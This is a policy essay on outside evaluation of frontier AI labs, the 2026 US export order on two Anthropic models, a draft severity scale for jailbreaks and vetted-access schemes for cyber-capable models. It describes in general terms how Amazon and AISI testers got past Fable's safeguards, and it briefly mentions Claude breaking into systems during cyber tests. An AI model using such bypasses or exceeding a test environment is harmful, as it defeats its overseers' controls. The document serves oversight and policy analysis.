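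In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving an outside team the same kind of continuing access as an employee. He compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people from METR can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

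Evaluators need more than access to be useful. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests. Her employer has an interest here because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but she is right about repeatability. A second group can check a result by rerunning a well-described test, which it can't do with an impression that METR's staff formed over weeks in the office.

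OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement fell short of the pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on September 12 to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. Suppose one of them is studying the company's monitoring and notices that a supposedly isolated test machine can reach the internet. She might have to ask permission before finding out why, which she could do freely with employee-like access.

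The table compares the rights under the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts, message records and staff, for seven agreed questions | Their own report, with a statement on important redactions | May redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Its own risk assessments | May redact, but has no veto |
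| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | A separate agreed scope for each | Their own findings | May redact confidential information and request delays |

Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, so a finding about the first model published two months late would have described a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Some delays are justified, for example when the company needs time to fix a security hole that an assessor has found. A fixed maximum delay, like the 90 days in the safe harbour proposal, would allow for that without letting the company put off an awkward report indefinitely.

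### How redaction has worked in practice

The best test so far of Anthropic's redaction rights is a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days in total, compared with 18 on site for the OpenAI inquiry. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

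Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had described the redactions it could require from the embedded team as narrow, but for this study, at least, it had the right to remove any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used that right, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

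In November, a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't give them the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's commercial reason is plausible, since competitors would be interested in evidence of how a company speeds up its research. But it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a few MPs, who could read it in confidence, than from the public. White's letter didn't offer the MPs confidential access.

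Even so, without this access outsiders would not have learned that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it had told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this disagreement even though Anthropic could redact its evidence.

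In an earlier case in May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of another Anthropic risk report, so readers could see what had changed. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of the update.

### Objections to METR's role

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

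The comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. METR's main power is to publish, and its refusal to take payment makes that power more credible. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need access to their models and records. An obvious remedy is to make that access hard to withdraw, for example by granting it for a fixed term that the company can't cut short after a critical finding.

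Independent evaluators are hard to find because the field is small, and the researchers best able to read a model's reasoning records often know the people who built it. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, especially if the company didn't choose all of them.

Outside access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried without success to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident revealed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. The team embedded at Anthropic works on company equipment, which should reduce this risk.

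Third-party testing environments can also be a weak point. After Claude's break-ins during cyber tests, Anthropic said it would tighten its controls over these environments, and its testing partner, Irregular, began its own investigation.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

A government tester can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. The British institute usually tests leading models before release. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Antipov reports that Anthropic also restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

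A senior American official told *Politico* that the developers were American companies and that the government had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

This is the head-start argument applied to allies. It is somewhat persuasive for a model that could find flaws in government systems, but it doesn't fit these releases well. Once the models were on sale, British testers could use the filtered versions like any other customer, but they had lost the chance to raise a problem before release and still needed the developers' help to test without filters. METR, a private organisation, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day the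 model came out.

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration. The reversal doesn't require them to share models. In her December letter, White wrote that Anthropic's work with the institute was continuing.

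A second government's tests are most useful when they can contradict the first government's results. If the United States can decide when Britain gets access to a model, British testers will find it harder to correct an American mistake in time.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, could make outside scrutiny more common. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

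The phrase "auditors or evaluators" covers very different jobs. An auditor might confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its written procedures, while an evaluator such as METR might read a model's reasoning to see whether the procedures work. A company could pass the first check and fail the second. OpenAI already presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord.

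Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for audits of the largest risks. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still young, and that companies don't make standard claims about it that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor would therefore have to rely on private judgement, which other researchers couldn't learn from. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that people can develop standards from it.

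Her objection applies less to much of cybersecurity, where an auditor could check claims that are already quite precise. The auditor could test whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet, rerun a sample of defensive requests to see how many the filters block, or count how many applicants a vetting programme rejects and how many approved users it later catches misusing a model. A company could publish those numbers without revealing an exploit or a training secret.

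## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike outside evaluators, who can criticise a company's safeguards, a government can force the company to withdraw a model. The United States did this in June 2026, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days. Governments normally use export controls to limit which weapons and militarily useful technologies companies may send or reveal to foreigners.

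### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

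Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei declined. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told *Politico* that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort".

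The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

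### Clearance and withdrawal

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter of June 26, which cleared a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

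The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was still consulting the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic no longer legally needed a licence, so the government now influenced access through its relationship with the company.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It also made several promises, some of which extended cooperation begun nearly two years earlier. Before releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic would let officials test the model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic staff. It would tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It would also provide staff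 and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Officials didn't say which of these steps had changed their minds, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that neither side immediately explained the withdrawal. Some of the promises may have been conditions of the deal, and Anthropic may have offered others to avoid another order.

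The order affected other developers too. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. At a congressional hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). This threat puts pressure on developers to follow a process that is nominally voluntary.

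### The legal basis

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

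Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor basis for the order because the order also barred Canadian programmers and British hospitals.

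It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it, because the parameters stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau published opinions that using cloud software remotely isn't an export unless the technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests at least some lawmakers think the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

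The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. The law can treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sees only a model's answers hasn't received its technology. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which engineers can sometimes do. The deemed-export rule exempts the running version despite that possibility.

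An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the question unsettled. Kessler told Congress that other government departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree that the evidence justified the order.

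Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick about that evidence. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Other developers needed those answers too, because they could not tell whether their own models might face a similar order.

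### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking connections from abroad wouldn't have been enough because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. A customer's address or payment card doesn't prove citizenship.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and products, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to the provider's site. If an American bank had connected Fable to its coding software, Anthropic would have seen the bank's requests but not the nationalities of the programmers who sent them. The bank would have had to check its staff and contractors and block some of them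 within its own software. Anthropic could perhaps have restored access to customers one by one as they completed such checks, but it couldn't have done this for hundreds of millions of users on a Friday night. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it affected American customers too.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, the order would have let an American ransomware criminal keep using Fable while barring a hospital's incident responder in Toronto. A rule limited to a few hostile governments would have better fit the stated concern about military intelligence, although spies can use somebody else's account. The government largely dropped the nationality criterion in its June 26 letter, which let foreign employees use Mythos 5 if they worked for an approved organisation.

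### What defenders lost

Project Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 three days after its release. Those on the government's list waited two weeks to get it back, and the rest waited longer. The order didn't name the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners could presumably return to it for work already under way. If so, they went without Mythos 5's improvements over Mythos Preview and lost the time it took to switch.

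Defenders using Fable probably lost less help with security than one might expect from the shutdown, because Fable's filters already sent flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Programmers doing ordinary work lost more, including those whose requests for help writing secure code would have passed the filters.

The shutdown also probably didn't delay many open-source repairs, because volunteer maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Companies that repair their own code quickly had more to lose. Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that stayed open because of the shutdown.

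Outside the United States, people worried about depending on a service that Washington could cut off. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few of them could have relied on it yet, but the US government could also cut off a model they did rely on. SiliconANGLE also reports that a European Commission spokesman objected to discrimination against partners, and that French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies.

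The new classifier, with its extra false alarms, affected defenders for longer than the shutdown did. Users everywhere, including Americans, got back a more restricted model than they had before the government intervened.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, to read Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers tested models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Their finding depends on the fact that help with repairing code can reveal its flaws. Moussouris regarded the results as ordinary defensive work, because defenders constantly ask models to fix code and write tests that confirm the repair. She argued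 that meaningfully blocking such requests would make the model worse for defence.

Officials believed a safeguard had failed within days of release. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had used the same head-start argument to justify Project Glasswing. Officials were also angry about how the company had responded, and a senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the order on that response.

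Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote on release day that his team had got harmful answers from Fable within a few hours, despite its safeguards. With two more days of work, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps. That seems a more serious failure than the one Amazon found, but there is no sign that it prompted the order.

Kessler told Congress that the government had acted on its own assessment of the risk. When a congresswoman asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is in the same department as his agency. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if officials thought even a small chance of failure was too high for this model, but Lutnick didn't make that argument in his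 letter.

Anthropic also tested whether Amazon's technique gave users anything they couldn't get from other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws Fable had found. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

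These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they make it hard to argue that what Fable produced for Amazon was dangerous. They are less informative about what else the bypass might have unlocked, because testing Fable on flaws that weaker models can find can't show whether the bypass would also help it find harder ones. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable couldn't find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel on request and that Amazon hadn't claimed it could. Testers could have checked whether the bypass helped with harder flaws by trying it on ones that Mythos 5 could find and older models couldn't.

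Moussouris was partly right about the repair to Fable. It made the model less useful for routine programming, as she had predicted. But Anthropic blocked the technique almost every time, which she had thought nobody could meaningfully do.

Stamos organised an open letter to ask the government to lift the order. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories argued that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They asked the government to base restrictions on scientific evidence and enforce them openly and fairly.

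Some security professionals were unconvinced by the letter. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, thought the letter contradicted itself. If other models are about as good as Fable, defenders lose little without it, but if Fable is much better, an attacker who gets past its filters gains more. The letter's case is stronger if Fable and Mythos are considered separately. Amazon's technique seems to have given Fable users only what they could get elsewhere, while Glasswing partners lost abilities that ordinary customers had never had. But as Korman pointed out, most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

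### A scale for safeguard failures

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the security industry's system for rating software flaws. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

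The table applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if weaker models give the same help |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | More than one flaw, so above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Lower, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
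| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Low while the report was private, high once the press had described it |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level, but if the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other three scores. On its own evidence, Amazon's finding is therefore level 0. If officials had shown that the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable could find, the gain would have been above zero and the publicity would have counted towards a higher level. If the scale had been in place, the two sides would at least have known which test to run.

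The result also depends on which tools the assessor compares the model with. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is sensible, since attackers gain nothing from a model that tells them what they can easily learn elsewhere. However, it gives a developer an incentive to argue that its competitors' models are just as easy to misuse, so an independent assessor should choose the models for comparison.

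*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported bypass, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Severity would depend on how many kinds of request the bypass works for, whether it still works during long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. The response could then range from a repair to identity checks to withdrawal of the model. Under this process, officials would have had to compare Fable with its competitors before deciding whether to shut it down.

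Anthropic called its scale an early draft and invited criticism. By early December 2026, no other developer or government appeared to have adopted it.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Export controls have applied to defensive security work before. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 they added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later joined the US technical experts who helped renegotiate those controls, says the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence.

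For example, if the maintainer of the photo library lived in Germany, an American researcher might have needed a licence before sending him details of a new exploit, while an attacker who had found the same flaw wouldn't have applied for one. Wassenaar members agreed exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in December 2017, four years after they introduced the controls.

Moussouris argues that the Fable order was the same mistake. In both cases, governments tried to control a capability that attackers and defenders share, and defenders were more likely to obey. The order was also harder to challenge in advance, because Lutnick imposed it by private letter without asking outside experts what it might disrupt. But the government corrected it within weeks, partly because the shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people. An order affecting only a few incident-response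 firms might have lasted much longer.

The precedent suggests that any future export rule for models should exempt disclosure and incident response from the start. Such an exemption would be harder to apply to models than to flaw reports, because a model provider often can't tell a researcher's request from an attacker's. When a researcher sends details of a flaw to a maintainer, authorities can later check who sent what to whom.

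An exemption for exploit development would therefore have to depend on who the user is, as Lutnick's list of approved organisations did. But the government could exempt explaining an attack log or a malware sample whoever the user is, because the explanation would help an attacker very little. The hospital investigator could then start work without waiting for a licence, whatever her nationality.

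## Designs for a vetted access regime

If permission to develop exploits has to depend on who the user is, somebody must decide which users qualify, on what evidence and for how long. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for this in 2026. In June 2025, the think tank IAPS had published a framework that outlined much of what they built. IAPS called its approach "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

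### The differential access framework

IAPS describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous.

Under Promote Access, the developer makes a lower-risk model widely available, perhaps with open weights, and offers discounts, grants or technical help to encourage defenders to adopt it. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its customers are and gives the more trusted ones looser limits. Deny by Default is for abilities that would give a small criminal group the power of a state or make ordinary defences useless. The developer serves only a few chosen defenders, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments can use the model.

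Even then, IAPS wants the developer to find some way to help defenders, because an attacker may steal the model or build an equally capable one while defenders have nothing to prepare with.

The developer chooses an approach by rating the model from 0 to 6 on a scale based on one from Britain's AI Security Institute. Level 2 corresponds to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, level 4 to an expert, and levels 5 and 6 to states with moderate and large resources. The developer tests separate skills, such as finding flaws, writing attack tools and avoiding detection, and uses the highest score as the model's rating.

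This is cautious but crude. A model that reached level 5 only at reading intrusion logs would face the same limits as one that wrote level 5 exploits, although reading logs is much less useful to an attacker. The scale also measures what a model can do rather than what it adds to the tools attackers already have. IAPS partly corrects for this by suggesting Promote Access when open-weight models are already as good. It also admits that the level is only a stand-in for real risk, and that developers will struggle to justify any particular degree of restriction without better studies of likely attacks.

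Defenders get two ratings. Maturity covers how secure they are and how easily they could adopt the tools, and criticality covers how much other people depend on them. IAPS picks out three groups:

- Keystone Defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, rate highly on both.
- Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many power and water companies, matter a great deal but lack the staff or modern equipment to use the tools well.
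- Force Multipliers, such as independent bug hunters and academics, are less critical themselves but have the skill to make everyone's software safer.

IAPS ranks the Force Multipliers below the other two groups. It expects them to be among the first to lose access when a model's abilities increase sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic have since done something similar by reserving most of their help with exploit development for organisations.

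The power and water companies may need a different kind of help. IAPS looked at five well-known attacks or campaigns against infrastructure. In three of them, including the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, the attackers exploited no major software flaw. Colonial had a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. A model that finds unknown flaws wouldn't have prevented that attack, but one that checks settings might have, and its users need little or no vetting.

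### What developers have tried since

The framework ends with four example schemes. Developers have since tried something close to each of them.

| IAPS's scheme | How it would work | Closest attempt by late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Security vendors and startups get early access, and governments provide test sites and trial rules | OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with security companies | The companies supply models, not public test sites |
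| Dual-use authorisation | Many verified researchers may request exploits that a filter blocks for everyone else | OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetting programmes | Individuals get little help with exploits |
| Rapid response force | A small group of Keystone Defenders works on flaws and threat detection with new models | Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June |
| Adversarial testing as a service | The model's owner runs it for defenders, imitating an attack by a state | Mythos 5 scans inside Claude Security | Scans code instead of attacking a network |

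IAPS also suggested that developers agree on a standard period of early access, such as 90 days for major software companies to check their own products. Glasswing's partners had about two months before Anthropic released a filtered model of the same class to everyone. No common period exists, so a software company can't plan its repairs around one. BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, asked in June for a "structured and predictable process" that gives trusted defenders early access.

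The schemes are better at giving people models than at getting flaws repaired. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They argue that defenders will waste the head start unless somebody sorts the findings, makes them usable and distributes them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly treats trusted access as useful when combined with quick prioritisation and effective repair. The backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers supports both arguments.

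### Who should decide

A developer knows its model best, sees how customers use it and can close an account in minutes. But it also has a commercial interest in pleasing customers, and some applicants may be its competitors. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says developers see only part of the threat. A company checking an applicant may not know, for example, that an intelligence agency has linked the applicant's firm to a foreign spy service.

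An independent body could avoid some of the conflicts of interest. In its 2025 framework, IAPS suggested that a third party might run the checks or accredit people as qualified cyber experts, much as Longpre and colleagues wanted universities to vouch for researchers who test AI systems. A bug hunter would then apply once instead of applying to each developer separately. IAPS didn't work out who would pay for the body or who would be liable for its mistakes.

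With a shared credential, one vetting mistake affects access to every participating developer's models. Suppose a genuine researcher has an 80% chance of passing any one check and an impostor has a 10% chance. If three developers check them independently, the researcher has a 99% chance of getting access to at least one model, but the impostor has a 27% chance. With one shared check, their chances stay at 80% and 10%. The shared check keeps out more impostors, but one who passes gets access to all three models, and a researcher who fails gets access to none. A shared credential therefore needs a better appeal process than a single company's programme does.

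Governments can search criminal and intelligence records that companies can't, and can punish applicants who lie. Their legal power to control access is less certain. Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that the US administration lacks the authority to make developers submit models for vetting, and proposes a voluntary route through CAISI and CISA. The proposal covers testing models before release, not approving their users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly distinguishes between access for governments, for outside evaluators and for defenders, and warns that debates about national security conflate them. The closest the United States has come to licensing users was the list of organisations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

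A government can also help without deciding who uses a model. IAPS thinks government is best placed to help defenders who have access but lack the money or expertise to use it. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes another option, a federal clearinghouse proposed in the June 2 executive order that would coordinate scanning software, checking flaws and distributing patches. Glasswing's findings have piled up in this process.

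The remaining option is to give everyone access and rely on monitoring. Promote Access comes closest to this, since IAPS wants developers to pair it with monitoring for misuse where possible. Monitoring alone is enough for the kind of work David Sacks had in mind, which Chinese models already do without trouble. It is not enough for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, because an attacker may already have the exploits he wanted by the time the provider catches him, even if that takes only a few answers.

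### How the United States vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States has vetted researchers for access to dangerous pathogens for more than 20 years. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by two federal agencies, covers organisms and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. A laboratory must list its staff, its pathogens, its rooms and the work it plans. Inspectors visit before the programme registers the laboratory, which typically has to renew its registration at least every three years.

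Each person who will handle the material needs a separate check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page, the laboratory nominates the person, and the FBI receives a form and fingerprints. The program's *FAQ* lists the grounds for disqualification, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, being in the country illegally and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Officials may also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must also assess their staff's suitability.

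At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because of their immigration status. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which is roughly the same scale, so individual checks are evidently manageable for a scheme of that size.

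They can also be slow. One laboratory application approved in 2024 dated from 2019. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a researcher at a US Army laboratory said that getting into a high-security lab took about a month in 1998 but six to nine months by 2010. The Army adds its own requirements, so this isn't typical of every laboratory. Government approval can also stall for reasons unrelated to safety. During a 43-day gap in federal funding in autumn 2025, the programme could carry out only some of its functions, although the Federal Select Agent Program's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary* says that 88% of that year's inspection reports came out on time.

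In 2015 the US government asked scientists and laboratories what burdens the rules placed on them. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) summarises comments from 118 people. Several said their institution employed at least one full-time person just for compliance. Late approvals had made researchers miss funding deadlines, and a shortage of cleared staff could delay tests on patients' samples. Many said that scientists were leaving the field, but they provided no data.

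*The Scientist* reported an analysis in which the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of research funding fell from 17 to 3. The pathogen rules probably explain only part of this fall. Anthrax and Ebola research grew overall after the United States tightened the law in 2002, and a sudden increase in funding can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, for instance when the money goes to secure buildings. Security research could also become less efficient if testers spend their time on applications for access. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015) cites an argument by Casadevall and Relman that the pathogen rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on countermeasures. Critics of cyber filters now make the same argument.

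The programme has a good safety record. It reports no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003, no resulting illness among the public, and no thefts in 2024. Some scientists credited the inspections with making laboratories more careful. It is unclear how many thefts the background checks prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have attempted one without them.

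Some of the programme's methods would transfer badly to AI. Laboratories must keep inventories of their samples, but scientists pointed out that someone could remove an invisible amount and grow as much as they wanted from it. An exploit is even easier to copy, and copying it leaves the original in place. Applicants must also be physically in the United States for their check, which is reasonable for people entering an American laboratory but would exclude much of the world's security talent.

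### What a regime must specify

If an access regime restricts specific activities instead of the whole subject of cybersecurity, a rule aimed at exploits won't stop a hospital from analysing malware. Someone then has to keep updating the restrictions, because an ability that is rare in May may be available in an open-weight model by November. IAPS recommends reviewing access on a regular schedule and after unexpected discoveries.

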